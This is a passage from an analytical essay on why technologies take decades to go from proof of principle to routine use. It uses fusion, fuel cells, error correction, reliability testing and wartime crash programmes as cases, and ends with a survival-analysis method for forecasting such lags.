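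The companies expect power plants sooner than the scientists at Livermore do. After the 2022 shot, Budil said it would take a few decades of research before anyone could build one, the trade magazine Buildings reported. She was mainly describing laser fusion, which needs more engineering work than tokamaks do. Still, a plant in the early 2030s would require a first machine to pass breakeven and a second, much larger one to make its own fuel and run for months. Both would also have to arrive roughly on time, and nothing in fusion's record so far suggests that they will.

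### How a fuel cell works

A fuel cell makes electricity from a chemical reaction without burning anything. In the most common type, hydrogen enters on one side, where a catalyst, usually platinum, splits it into protons and electrons. A membrane lets the protons cross but blocks the electrons, which travel through an outside circuit, where they can do useful work. On the other side, the protons and electrons combine with oxygen to form water. A single cell gives less than a volt, so manufacturers stack dozens or hundreds together. Unlike a battery, which runs down when it has used up the chemicals inside it, a fuel cell keeps going as long as it has a supply of fuel.

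The Welsh scientist William Grove described the fuel cell effect in 1839. He put platinum strips in dilute sulphuric acid, supplied one with hydrogen and the other with oxygen, and measured a current. By 1842 he had joined many such cells into what he called a gas battery. It produced very little power, because the reaction took place only along the thin line where gas, acid and metal met. Later in the century steam engines and dynamos began to supply electricity far more cheaply, so few people had a reason to improve Grove's device.

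The English engineer Francis Thomas Bacon, who started work in the 1930s, solved the problem of power. He replaced the acid with an alkali, which allowed him to use nickel electrodes instead of platinum. He also made the electrodes porous, so that gas and liquid could meet over a large internal surface. In 1959, some 120 years after Grove's experiment, his team demonstrated a stack that produced about 5 kilowatts, enough to run a welding machine.

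### Good enough for astronauts

Spacecraft were an ideal first use for fuel cells, because batteries for a flight of one or two weeks would have been very heavy and hydrogen carries far more energy for its weight. Gemini 5 used fuel cells from General Electric on an eight-day flight in August 1965, only six years after Bacon's demonstration. The pressure in its oxygen supply fell early on and the crew had to switch off equipment for a while, but they completed the mission. Gemini 7 stayed up for two weeks that December.

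By the end of the 1960s, fuel cells were in routine use by trained crews with a generous budget. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney developed Bacon's design under licence for Apollo. Each spacecraft carried three units, and the astronauts drank the water the units produced. Apollo 13 lost power in 1970 because an oxygen tank exploded, not because the fuel cells were faulty. NASA used fuel cells in the Space Shuttle until 2011.

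None of this made fuel cells suitable for cars. NASA could afford expensive materials and hand-built units. Its rockets already used very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, so it knew how to store both. Apollo's alkaline cells ran on pure oxygen, which protected them from the carbon dioxide in ordinary air that slowly ruins such cells. The cells also had to last for only one flight. A two-week flight is 336 hours, while the US Department of Energy has set a target of 8,000 hours for cars, and a power supply for a building may have to run for 40,000 hours or more.

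### Cars: better cells and even better rivals

General Motors tested a van powered by fuel cells as early as 1966. The Electrovan could be driven on the road, but the fuel cells and the tanks of liquid hydrogen and oxygen filled most of the space behind the seats. The company built only one and never sold it.

In the 1980s, researchers at Los Alamos found ways to get similar power from fuel cells with about a tenth of the platinum. The Canadian firm Ballard made stacks compact enough to fit under a car's floor. Carmakers became confident, and in 1999 DaimlerChrysler said it would have fuel-cell cars on the market by 2004. Toyota began selling the Mirai in Japan in December 2014, ten years after DaimlerChrysler's target date.

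By then battery cars also offered a quiet drive with no exhaust fumes. The price of lithium-ion batteries fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and a battery car can charge from the electricity supply that nearly every home already has. Hydrogen cars need a network of filling stations, which companies are reluctant to build for so few cars, and the lack of stations puts off buyers. Shell closed its hydrogen stations for cars in California in 2024. Using electricity to make hydrogen and then turning it back into electricity in the car also wastes much of the energy, so a fuel-cell car run this way needs two to three times as much electricity per kilometre as a battery car.

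The research firm SNE Research counted about 13,000 fuel-cell vehicle sales worldwide in 2024, fewer than in 2023. People bought more than 17 million battery cars and plug-in hybrids that year. If batteries had stayed at their 2010 price, fuel-cell cars might well have sold in large numbers by now with their current technology.

### Homes and data centres

Fuel cells have done better in buildings, where weight and size matter less and many models can use natural gas from existing pipes. An American company sold 200-kilowatt units to hospitals and offices from the early 1990s, but these cost several times as much per kilowatt as an ordinary generator. In Japan, manufacturers have sold more than 500,000 small home units, which provide both hot water and electricity, since 2009. For years the government paid part of the price.

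The largest recent buyers of fuel cells are data centres. Bloom Energy, a Californian company founded in 2001, makes cells with a ceramic electrolyte that runs at about 800°C. At that temperature the cells need no platinum and can use natural gas, though this emits carbon dioxide. Bloom reported revenue from data centres and other customers of about $2 billion for 2025, up from about $1.5 billion in 2024. In October 2025 the investment firm Brookfield agreed to invest up to $5 billion in installing Bloom's cells at AI data centres. In January 2026 the utility American Electric Power disclosed an order for about $2.65 billion worth of the cells.

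Bloom's cells had been on sale for well over a decade by then and had improved only gradually. Demand rose suddenly because customers' alternatives had become worse. A new data centre may wait years for a grid connection, and gas turbine manufacturers have long queues of orders. Bloom delivered a system to the software company Oracle in 55 days. For an owner with expensive chips sitting idle, early delivery can be worth more than cheap electricity. Demand could weaken again if grid connections become faster or turbine makers expand, even if the cells continue to improve.

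### Which dates belong in a base rate?

| Case | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, wait for a proof of principle | 1934, first reactions | 2022, first shot above breakeven | 88 |
| Fusion power, capability lag | 2022 | Not reached | At least 4 |
| Fuel cells in spacecraft, capability lag | 1959, Bacon's stack | 1965–68, Gemini and Apollo | 6–9 |
| Fuel cells in cars, prototype to sale | 1966, Electrovan | 2014, Mirai | 48 |

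December 2022 is the most defensible date for the proof of principle of fusion as an energy source. The 1934 experiment showed that nuclei fuse, much as Adams and Day's selenium experiment showed that light can drive a current, but it did not indicate that fusion could release more energy than it requires. On this dating, fusion is a censored case with a capability lag of at least 4 years. Magnetic fusion has not yet had its own proof of principle, which SPARC may provide.

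A start date of 2022 leaves out decades of missed forecasts and can make fusion look like a young technology. Those decades belong in the record, but as a wait for the first working example. They are relevant to any proposal that nobody has yet made work, such as Drexler's molecular factories, and they suggest that sound basic physics does not guarantee an early demonstration. The 88 years should not be averaged with lags that start from a working prototype, like those in Gross and colleagues' study. A wartime crash programme took fission from discovery to a reactor in four years, which shows that even technologies based on closely related physics can develop at very different speeds.

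The choice of dates for fuel cells depends on the customer. Grove's date suits a history of the idea, but Bacon's 1959 stack is the better starting point for useful power. Measured from 1959, the capability lag for spacecraft was under ten years. For cars, 48 years passed between the first prototype and a model that ordinary drivers could buy. That is longer than the equivalent stage for any technology in Gross and colleagues' sample, though a car that sells a few thousand a year would not have qualified for the sample.

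The fuel cell shows how forecasters can go wrong by assuming that a technology adopted quickly in one market will be adopted as quickly in another. Someone who knew in 1968 that astronauts depended on fuel cells could reasonably have expected cars to use them within twenty years. A better forecast would have required asking how long the cells lasted, what they cost, where drivers would get hydrogen and how quickly batteries might improve. Only the question about batteries could not be answered at the time, and it turned out to matter most.

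## What makes the lag long, and how much can effort shorten it?

A demonstration has to work only once, but a useful product may depend on thousands of steps that all have to go right. Making it reliable and showing customers that it is can take years, even when scientists understand the underlying effect well. Slow experiments, difficult manufacturing and a lack of customers can add decades, and money shortens some of these delays much more than others.

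### Errors multiply

If each step of a process succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows. Cowie and colleagues, who built short carbon chains on silicon, placed a single carbon pair correctly in 93.4% of attempts, and their four-step sequence would succeed about 70% of the time. At 93.4% per step, a 100-step sequence would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

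| Success rate per step | Number of steps with even odds of success |
|---|---|
| 93.4% | 10 |
| 99% | About 70 |
| 99.9% | About 700 |
| 99.93% | About 1,000 |
| 99.99993% | About 1,000,000 |

The number of steps in the second column is roughly 0.7 divided by the failure rate, so raising the success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.99% lets a builder attempt a structure ten times as large. Even a million atoms make only a microscopic speck, so building a useful object one atom at a time would need a failure rate far below any in the 2026 experiments.

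The formula is only a first approximation. If failures cluster, for example because one bad tool spoils a whole batch, more runs will be error-free than the formula predicts. Fewer will be error-free if later steps are harder than early ones. Crowding may have made Cowie and colleagues' fourth step harder in this way.

### How error correction changes the calculation

A builder who can detect and undo a failed step can try it again. If each attempt succeeds 93.4% of the time, 1,000 steps would take about 1,070 attempts on average, plus the time for checking. Without correction, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be practically zero. The risk of a failure that nobody can repair still grows with each step. If one failure in ten is permanent, a 100-step structure has only about an even chance of being completed.

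In *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016) used this kind of correction to arrange 8,128 bits on a copper surface covered with chlorine atoms. Each bit was a chlorine atom next to a gap, and their order stood for 0 or 1. To move a gap, the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope made a neighbouring chlorine atom jump into it. With a good tip, more than 99% of the jumps went in the intended direction, but thousands of jumps in a row would almost certainly have included mistakes. So the microscope checked the result of each jump, and if a gap had gone the wrong way, a computer planned a new route from there.

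The computer took about ten minutes to arrange a block of 64 bits, or 9 seconds per bit, while the IBM letters of 1989 had taken about 38 minutes per atom. About 12% of the blocks lay on damaged areas, so the team marked them as broken and the program skipped them. Errors were unusually easy to correct, because a gap in the wrong place was undamaged and could be moved again. A carbon pair strongly bonded in the wrong place would probably be much harder to remove.

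Repair methods can arrive long after the process they repair. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have used microscope tips to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, the first step in placing dopant atoms. Pavliček, Majzik and colleagues (2017), in *Passivation of dangling bonds on hydrogenated Si(100)-2×1*, put the success rate of this removal at 80 to 90% after two decades of improvement. They also demonstrated what they believed was the first way to erase a single mistake, using the tip to carry a hydrogen atom to the site, but the tip eventually had to fetch more hydrogen from elsewhere. *Detecting and Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)* (2019) describes a quicker method, in which the operator removes a second hydrogen atom beside the mistake and a hydrogen molecule from the surrounding gas fills both places.

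Living cells also combine a fairly accurate copying process with a check for errors. According to *Fidelity of DNA replication*, the enzymes that copy DNA make about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 letters, and proofreading reduces the rate another 100 to 1,000 times. For the roughly 3 billion letters of the human genome, proofreading cuts the errors per copy from at least 30,000 to at most about 3,000. Other repair systems then remove most of the remaining errors.

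If retrying is impractical, engineers can add spare parts instead. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1956) showed how to build a reliable computing circuit from unreliable components by duplicating them and using the majority output. Matching a circuit of *n* perfect components takes a number of components proportional to *n* log *n* (Gacs and Reif 1988), which grows only slightly faster than *n*. The method works only if each component is already fairly reliable, because the components that compare the copies can also fail.

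Quantum computers have a similar threshold. Their basic units, qubits, make errors so often that engineers spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly check for errors. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains that adding physical qubits reduces the logical error rate only if the physical error rate is below a certain value. Above that value, the extra qubits add more errors than the checks can remove.

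Peter Shor published the first quantum error-correcting code in 1995, but hardware took almost three decades to become good enough for the most widely studied type of code. Google Quantum AI's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reported that each increase in the size of its code cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest version used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle. If that trend continued, ten more increases would bring the rate below one in a million, with about 1,500 physical qubits per logical qubit. Google also ran a simpler code and found bursts of related errors about once an hour. Error-correcting codes handle these bursts badly because they work best on independent errors.

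Progress can therefore look slow for decades and then speed up once each part is good enough for correction to help. According to *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026), researchers ran the first complete error-corrected computations in 2024 and 2025, though these were tiny. For this kind of technology, a forecaster can learn more from how far the error rate per step is from the threshold than from the number of years since the first demonstration.

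### Proving that a technology is reliable

Even a technology that is reliable enough needs evidence to prove it. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30, and warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove a treatment harmless.

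To show a success rate of at least 99.9%, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. Medical regulators use the same calculation to estimate how common a side effect could be if it never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In the sickle cell trial of Casgevy, for example, none of the 44 treated patients had a serious side effect that the investigators attributed to the edited cells, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

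Showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of trials. Road accidents in the United States kill roughly 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to collect such evidence, and concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving alone.

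How long the trials take depends on the technology. If each one takes a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours. If each takes a day, one machine needs more than eight years to run them all, but 100 machines could finish in a month. Extra machines don't shorten tests of wear. Testing whether a fuel cell lasts 40,000 hours takes over four and a half years of continuous running, and running 100 cells for 400 hours each would reveal little about the fourth year. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat or heavy loads, but they then need evidence that the harsher test causes the same failures as ordinary use.

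Major design changes add to the delay because results from the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. A team that keeps improving its product may have to repeat its longest tests, so developers often stop making improvements well before launch.

### Slow experiments and large machines

A team that needs 50 rounds of design and testing can finish within two months if each round takes a day, but needs 50 years if each takes a year. The length of each round partly explains why CRISPR spread through laboratories much faster than fusion has progressed. A biologist can test a new guide RNA within weeks, while ITER's partners have spent well over a decade making and assembling the parts of one fusion machine, and will discover some of its problems only when they switch it on.

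Wind power shows the advantage of starting small. Germany paid for Growian, a 3-megawatt turbine far larger than earlier commercial machines, with a rotor 100 metres across. It started up in 1983 and ran for only about 420 hours before its operators abandoned it. Danish firms started with turbines of a few tens of kilowatts, sold them to farmers and cooperatives, and corrected the faults in each new model. Bento and Wilson count the attempt to enlarge German and Dutch turbines rapidly among the failures that can result when governments push a technology to market too early.

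In a 2020 article in *Science*, Wilson and other colleagues compared small, mass-produced energy technologies with large ones and found that the small ones generally spread faster and became cheaper more quickly as manufacturers gained experience. A maker of solar panels or batteries gets thousands of chances to improve its product for each one that a builder of power stations gets.

Small products also tend to need less planning and financing, which may explain part of the difference. Some technologies can't start small. A tokamak, for example, has to be large enough to keep its plasma hot.

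### From a gram to a tonne

New materials face an extra delay because a working sample may be impossible to manufacture at a reasonable price. Works in Progress' *Getting materials out of the lab* (2024) explains that a laboratory may produce less than a gram a day, while a factory has to produce more than a tonne, over a million times as much. Scientists can report a success even if only a small fraction of their material has the desired property, but a manufacturer would have to throw the rest away. Engineers therefore have to make the output consistent, adapt the process to standard equipment and keep it running continuously.

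Some problems become visible only at a larger scale. A battery material might produce a few parts per million of a toxic by-product, too little to notice in a gram but enough to matter in a factory. Laboratory tests can also leave out the hardest part of the problem. Researchers often test new battery electrodes with an almost unlimited supply of lithium, and an electrode that does well in those tests may quickly ruin a real battery.

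Companies usually build a pilot plant first, partly to make enough material for certification tests, in which engineers measure how the material bends, burns and breaks, and how heat and pressure affect it. Standards are strictest for uses such as aircraft, where buyers will pay the most. A young company may therefore run out of money while still trying to qualify for the only market that could support it.

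Carbon fibre went through most of these difficulties. Roger Bacon, an American physicist, discovered high-strength carbon fibres in 1958. Manufacturers first sold carbon fibre as cheap home insulation. In the late 1960s Rolls-Royce tried it in aircraft engine blades, but they broke too easily on impact, and the failure contributed to the company's collapse in 1971. The Boeing 787, the first airliner made mostly of carbon fibre, flew in 2009.

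Works in Progress suggests that new materials typically take 40 to 50 years to become useful beyond their first niches, but this estimate rests mainly on carbon fibre and lithium-ion batteries. The length of the lag also depends on which use counts as the end. A golfer won a major tournament in Japan with a carbon-fibre club in 1972, 14 years after Bacon's discovery. Aircraft makers needed far more evidence before they could use the same material, because a broken wing is much more dangerous than a broken golf club.

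### Missing components, rules and customers

A working invention may have to wait for another one. James Watt patented a much more efficient steam engine in 1769, but he couldn't make a cylinder round enough to hold the steam. John Wilkinson solved the problem in the mid-1770s with a machine he had developed for boring cannon. Bento and Wilson think steam engines had such a long formative phase partly because other inventions had to appear before factories, ships and railways could all use them. Carbon capture is in a similar position today, because a power station that captures its carbon dioxide also needs a pipeline to take it away.

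Extra money for the original invention does little good if the missing part belongs to another industry. A government can sometimes pay for the missing part too, as it might with pipelines, but only if someone has correctly identified it.

Regulation can delay a technology directly, by banning a use, or indirectly, by requiring evidence that takes years to gather. For Casgevy, faster paperwork would have saved at most a few months. A lower standard of evidence would have saved more time, but at greater risk to patients.

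Weak demand is often harder to recognise than a technical problem. Early versions of a product are expensive, so few people buy them, and the maker has too few sales to bring down the price. Investors may decline to pay for a materials factory until someone finds a valuable use, while engineers can't look for uses until the material is affordable. Works in Progress suggests advance market commitments, in which a government or other buyer promises to purchase a product that meets certain requirements. These promises help most when the product is nearly ready, but they can't make an unknown process work.

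### Which characteristics predict a long lag?

Bento and Wilson tested whether simple characteristics could explain why the formative phase took 4 years for one energy technology and 85 for another. They divided their sixteen technologies into groups and compared the averages.

| Characteristic | Average formative phase |
|---|---|
| Ready substitute for an existing technology | 17 years |
| Not a ready substitute | 31 years |
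| Units above 1 megawatt | 22 years |
| Units below 1 megawatt | 24 years |
| Initial cost above $1,000 | 42 years |
| Initial cost below $1,000 | 25 years |
| Lasts 20 years or more in use | 22 years |
| Lasts less than 20 years | 22 years |

Ready substitutes were faster, as the researchers had expected. These are technologies that customers can use without new infrastructure or habits, such as wind turbines connected to an existing grid. Unit size and working life made almost no difference. The gap for initial cost looks large but could easily be due to chance, because it rests on only seven technologies.

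The evidence that ready substitutes have shorter lags is also weak. Bento and Wilson assigned the categories by judgement and used an 80% confidence level, which is much looser than usual. At that level, their ten comparisons would be expected to produce about two positive results by chance. Leaving out the stationary steam engine, which took 85 years, also lowers the average for technologies that weren't ready substitutes from 31 years to about 20, only slightly above the 17 for those that were. But Gross and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in their sample, and there are good practical reasons to expect one, so a forecaster can reasonably shorten an estimate a little for a straightforward replacement.

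Contrary to what Bento and Wilson expected, technologies whose units grew most in size had shorter formative phases, averaging 13 years compared with 24 for those that hardly grew. They attribute this to the wartime technologies in their sample, such as nuclear power, which developed faster because military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their inventions.

By Bento and Wilson's preferred dates, however, the formative phase of jet airliners ran from 1952 to 1959 and that of nuclear power from 1954 to 1967, after most of the wartime work on both had ended. Civilian engineers inherited technology that already worked, so these short phases are poor evidence of how quickly a new idea can reach the market.

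### How far have urgent efforts shortened the lag?

Four famous cases of rapid progress look very different depending on whether the count includes earlier work.

| Case | Rapid phase | Count from an earlier start |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1942–45, 3 years | From the discovery of fission in 1938, 7 years |
| Penicillin | 1941–45, 4 years | From Fleming's observation in 1928, 17 years |
| Covid-19 mRNA vaccines | January–December 2020, 11 months | From the first mRNA injections in mice in 1990, 30 years |
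| Gas turbines in Britain | 1990–95, 5 years | From their invention in 1949, 46 years |

#### Fission

Fission is the strongest example of effort speeding up a technology from the beginning. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists already understood a good deal about the nucleus. Within months they had shown that each fission releases spare neutrons that could split further nuclei, which made a chain reaction plausible. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one in December 1942, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945.

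The project's leaders saved time by doing work in parallel. They paid for several ways of enriching uranium, and for reactors to make plutonium, without knowing which would work. Engineers also began designing factories before scientists had finished their experiments. Fermi's reactor produced at most about 200 watts, and less than two years later a reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, started up with a design power of 250 million watts.

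Spare capacity and alternative routes helped when things went wrong. The Hanford reactor shut itself down soon after it started, because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing neutrons. The chemical company DuPont had added extra fuel channels as a precaution, and filling them solved the problem. In 1944 the bomb designers found that their simplest design wouldn't work with plutonium, so they moved people and money to another design.

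The Manhattan Project didn't shorten the work needed for an ordinary commercial product. The army wanted a few bombs at almost any price, and used the uranium bomb without first testing a complete one, but electricity companies needed reactors that could run for decades at a competitive cost. Gross and colleagues date France's first commercial reactor to 1959 and widespread use there to 1980.

#### Penicillin

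Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria in one of his dishes, but he couldn't purify the active substance, penicillin. Few people worked on it until Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began a project at Oxford in 1939. They cured infected mice in 1940, and in February 1941 they treated a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days, then died after the supply ran out.

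The main obstacle was producing enough penicillin, and the American government and drug companies tried several ways to increase production. Researchers in Peoria, Illinois, found that a waste product from corn processing greatly increased the yield, and a mouldy melon from a local market provided a more productive strain. Firms that already made other chemicals by fermentation knew how to grow moulds in large tanks. By the Normandy landings of June 1944 the Allies had enough penicillin for their wounded soldiers, and American pharmacies began selling it in March 1945.

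Clinical testing was quick because the benefit was obvious. Patients recovered within days from infections that were usually fatal, so doctors didn't need a large trial to see that the drug worked.

Hundreds of British and American chemists in the same wartime programme tried to make penicillin without the mould, and failed. Many people expected synthesis to be the better method in the long run. The chemists had money and urgency, but the molecule broke down under the usual reactions. John Sheehan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology succeeded only in 1957, and manufacturers still use mould. If fermentation had been as difficult as synthesis, the whole crash programme might have failed.

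#### The Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. The American company Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March, and Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that tell the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Most of its components existed before the pandemic. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a chemical change to mRNA that stopped the immune system from reacting too strongly to it. Other researchers had developed the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved a drug that used similar particles. Work on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and how to hold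 it in the right shape. Like the doctors who treated KJ with personalised gene editing, the vaccine developers were adapting an existing platform.

The biggest time savings came from removing waits between stages. Companies started large trials before the earlier ones had finished, and regulators examined results as they arrived. Governments paid for factories and doses in advance, so manufacturers could start production without risking bankruptcy if the vaccine failed. Infections were also so common that the trials quickly had enough cases to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Much of this would be wasteful for an ordinary product, since most experimental vaccines fail.

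Safety follow-up was harder to shorten, so the developers cut the wait for evidence of benefit much more than the wait for evidence about rare harms. Volunteers needed two doses, three or four weeks apart, and the FDA asked for a median of two months of observation after the second. Pfizer's trial gave the vaccine to about 22,000 people. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appeared among them could still affect about one person in 7,000. Doctors recognised heart inflammation as a rare side effect, mainly in young men, only in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

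#### Gas turbines in Britain

British power companies quickly adopted efficient gas-fired plants once European restrictions on burning gas for electricity ended in 1990. By 1995, the plants' total capacity had reached a fifth of its later peak, according to Gross and colleagues. The electricity market had also just opened to competition, which gave new companies a reason to build.

British buyers could order a product that companies abroad had been using since the 1970s, so no urgent research programme was necessary. A rule had delayed adoption, and removing it shortened the adoption lag without changing the capability lag. Adoption can jump in the same way wherever a product is used routinely in one country but is illegal or unprofitable in another.

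### Well-funded efforts that stayed slow

Famous crash programmes are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. Governments also tend to start crash programmes when experts already think success is close. A fair estimate of what urgency and money achieve would need a list of programmes chosen when they began, including those that later failed.

In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and charities have since spent billions of dollars, and companies have run several large trials, but no regulator has approved a vaccine. HIV mutates rapidly and hides inside the patient's cells. Most people recovered from Covid-19, so researchers had good reason to believe that a vaccine could help the immune system defeat the virus. They had no such example for HIV, because hardly anyone clears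 the infection naturally.

Other expensive efforts failed because circumstances changed. Bento and Wilson mention two American programmes of the early 1980s that responded to expected shortages. One was for breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, and the other was for synthetic fuels, made largely from coal and shale. Uranium then turned out to be plentiful and the price of oil fell, so a working plant would have had few customers. Fusion's delays, by contrast, came mainly from physics and engineering problems that remain unsolved after decades of public funding.

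The successful programmes started from a better position. The makers of penicillin had to produce more of a drug they knew worked in patients. The Covid-19 vaccine developers had a tested delivery method and a known target. Fission needed more new science, but early experiments and calculations showed that a chain reaction was likely. In each case, several teams could share much of the remaining work and begin later stages before earlier ones had finished.

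A large budget therefore justifies a shorter forecast only if money can speed up the slowest remaining stage. A company that has a working process and needs a factory may save years by building it early, at the risk of losing the investment. A company that doesn't know why its prototype fails can pay for more experiments, but it can't know how many it will need. If the product has to last ten years, some of the evidence will take years to collect however much the company spends, and faster work on other stages can't bring the total below that time.

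## How can past lags be turned into a forecast?

Past lags give a forecaster a number to start from. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a team estimating how long it will need to design an academic curriculum. The team can reason from its own plans and members (the inside view) or find out how long earlier teams took (the outside view). To take the outside view of a technology, a forecaster chooses a reference class, fixes the start and end points, lists the lags, adds unfinished cases, and allows for the time already passed.

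### Estimating lags when some cases are unfinished

The thirteen technologies that Gross and colleagues dated are a convenient reference class because every lag runs from the first laboratory test to 20% of peak use. Twelve had reached that level, after 20, 22, 27, 27, 29, 32, 39, 40, 44, 46, 55 and 69 years. The thirteenth, LED lighting, had not reached it after 24 years.

Atom manipulation and controlled fusion are also not yet in routine use. Eigler and Schweizer reported writing letters with xenon atoms in 1990, so the lag for atom manipulation is already at least 36 years. For fusion it is at least 66 years if the count starts in about 1960, by which time researchers at Los Alamos had produced fusion in a hot plasma. December 2022 is a better date for the proof of principle, but Gross and colleagues also use early start dates. They count nuclear power from 1941, when a British committee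 proposed it, before anyone had built a working reactor.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method for such data in 1958, and medical researchers often use it to study how long patients survive. The *Kaplan-Meier estimate* gives the share of cases still waiting after *t* years:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

The formula has one factor for each lag, up to *t* years, at which at least one technology finished. In each factor, *d* is the number that finished after exactly that many years, and *n* is the number still waiting just before that point. An unfinished technology counts towards *n* only up to its present age, so it provides evidence about the years it has already lasted without the forecaster having to guess when it will finish.

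All fifteen technologies took at least 20 years. One finished at 20, so the share still unfinished is 14/15, or 93.3%. One of the remaining fourteen finished at 22, which lowers the share to 93.3% × 13/14 = 86.7%. LED lighting drops out at 24, leaving twelve. Two of those finished at 27, which lowers the share to 86.7% × 10/12 = 72.2%. The remaining steps work the same way.

| Years | Still waiting just before | Finished | Share still waiting after | Share without fusion and atom manipulation |
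|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 1 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 22 | 14 | 1 | 86.7% | 84.6% |
| 27 | 12 | 2 | 72.2% | 67.7% |
| 29 | 10 | 1 | 65.0% | 59.2% |
| 32 | 9 | 1 | 57.8% | 50.8% |
| 39 | 7 | 1 | 49.5% | 42.3% |
| 40 | 6 | 1 | 41.3% | 33.8% |
| 44 | 5 | 1 | 33.0% | 25.4% |
| 46 | 4 | 1 | 24.8% | 16.9% |
| 55 | 3 | 1 | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| 69 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The median lag is the shortest time by which at least half the cases had reached routine use. Including the two added cases leaves the median at 39 years but raises the chance of a lag of more than 40 years from 34% to 41%.

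Gross and colleagues reported a median of 32 years for the same thirteen technologies because they counted LED lighting as if it had finished at 24 years. Treating 24 years as a minimum instead raises the median by seven years, which shows how coarse an estimate from thirteen cases is. The usual 95% interval around the 41% runs from about 15% to 68%. Lags longer than 69 years are clearly possible, and the last row shows zero only because the car, the last technology left in the calculation, finished at 69 years.

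The end points don't match exactly either. The twelve finished technologies had come into widespread use, while atom manipulation and fusion haven't reached even routine capability. Their present ages are still safe minimums, but the table forecasts widespread use, so its times are too long for someone who wants only the time to routine capability. A forecaster can get closer to that time by counting only to first sale. Among the thirteen, only solar power took more than 30 years to reach first sale, which puts the chance of such a long first stage at 8%. Adding the two unfinished cases raises that chance to 20% but moves the median only from 18 years to 19.

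### Allowing for the years already waited

A technology that has already waited 35 years can't have one of the shorter lags, so the forecaster should compare it only with cases that lasted at least that long. The chance that it finishes within the next ten years is

1 − *S*(*t* + 10)/*S*(*t*)

where *t* is the number of years it has waited. With all fifteen cases, 57.8% were still waiting after 35 years and 33.0% after 45, so the chance is 1 − 33.0/57.8, or 43%.

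The same adjustment changes the expected date. Among technologies still not in routine use 35 years after proof of principle, the median total lag is 46 years, so 11 more years is a better estimate than the four implied by the overall median of 39.

| Years already waited | Chance of finishing within ten years, 13 cases | With fusion and atom manipulation | 13 cases, if half of all technologies never arrive |
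|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| 20 | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| 35 | 50% | 43% | 17% |

In the two middle columns, a technology looks more promising the longer it has gone without reaching routine use. That is correct for technologies that eventually succeed, since they have to get there at some point. But a forecaster doesn't know whether a technology will succeed, and a long wait is evidence that it won't.

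The chance of success therefore needs its own estimate. If *p* is the chance, at the start, that the technology will ever arrive, the chance of finishing within the next ten years becomes

*p* × [*S*(*t*) − *S*(*t* + 10)] / [*p* × *S*(*t*) + 1 − *p*]

As an illustration only, the last column of the table assumes a 50% chance (*p*) that the technology will ever arrive. After 35 years without success, that chance has fallen to 34%, which is why the ten-year chance stays at 17% instead of rising.

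Estimates of *p* have to come from studies that include failures. About one in twenty of the promising medical findings from 1979 to 1983 had led to a licensed treatment two decades later. With *p* = 5%, every figure in the last column would be below 2%. A *p* of 5% is probably too low for a device that already works in a laboratory, but it shows that *p* can affect the forecast more than the whole list of lags.

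### How the choice of cases and dates can mislead

Fusion and atom manipulation are in the calculation because they are famous for taking a long time. Including them corrects for a dataset made up of successes, but it also biases the estimate towards long lags. Adding penicillin and the atomic bomb would bias it towards short ones. A fair sample would have to include forgotten cases too, as it would for crash programmes.

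The start dates matter just as much. If fusion's start date is 2022, only 4 years have passed. That is shorter than the time any other technology took to finish, so fusion no longer affects the result, and the chance of taking more than 40 years falls from 41% to 36%. If the start date for atom manipulation is also moved, to the first repeated, planned additions of carbon in 2026, the chance falls to 34%. A forecaster who already expects a long or short wait can easily find a reason to prefer the date that supports that expectation. The best protection is to write down the definitions before looking up any dates, and then to repeat the calculation with the most plausible alternatives.

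The Kaplan-Meier method also assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as the other cases that have waited as long. This was reasonable for LED lighting, which was already on sale in 2016, but it is doubtful for fusion, which still has unsolved problems that gas turbines and solar panels never had.

### When forecasters choose different reference classes

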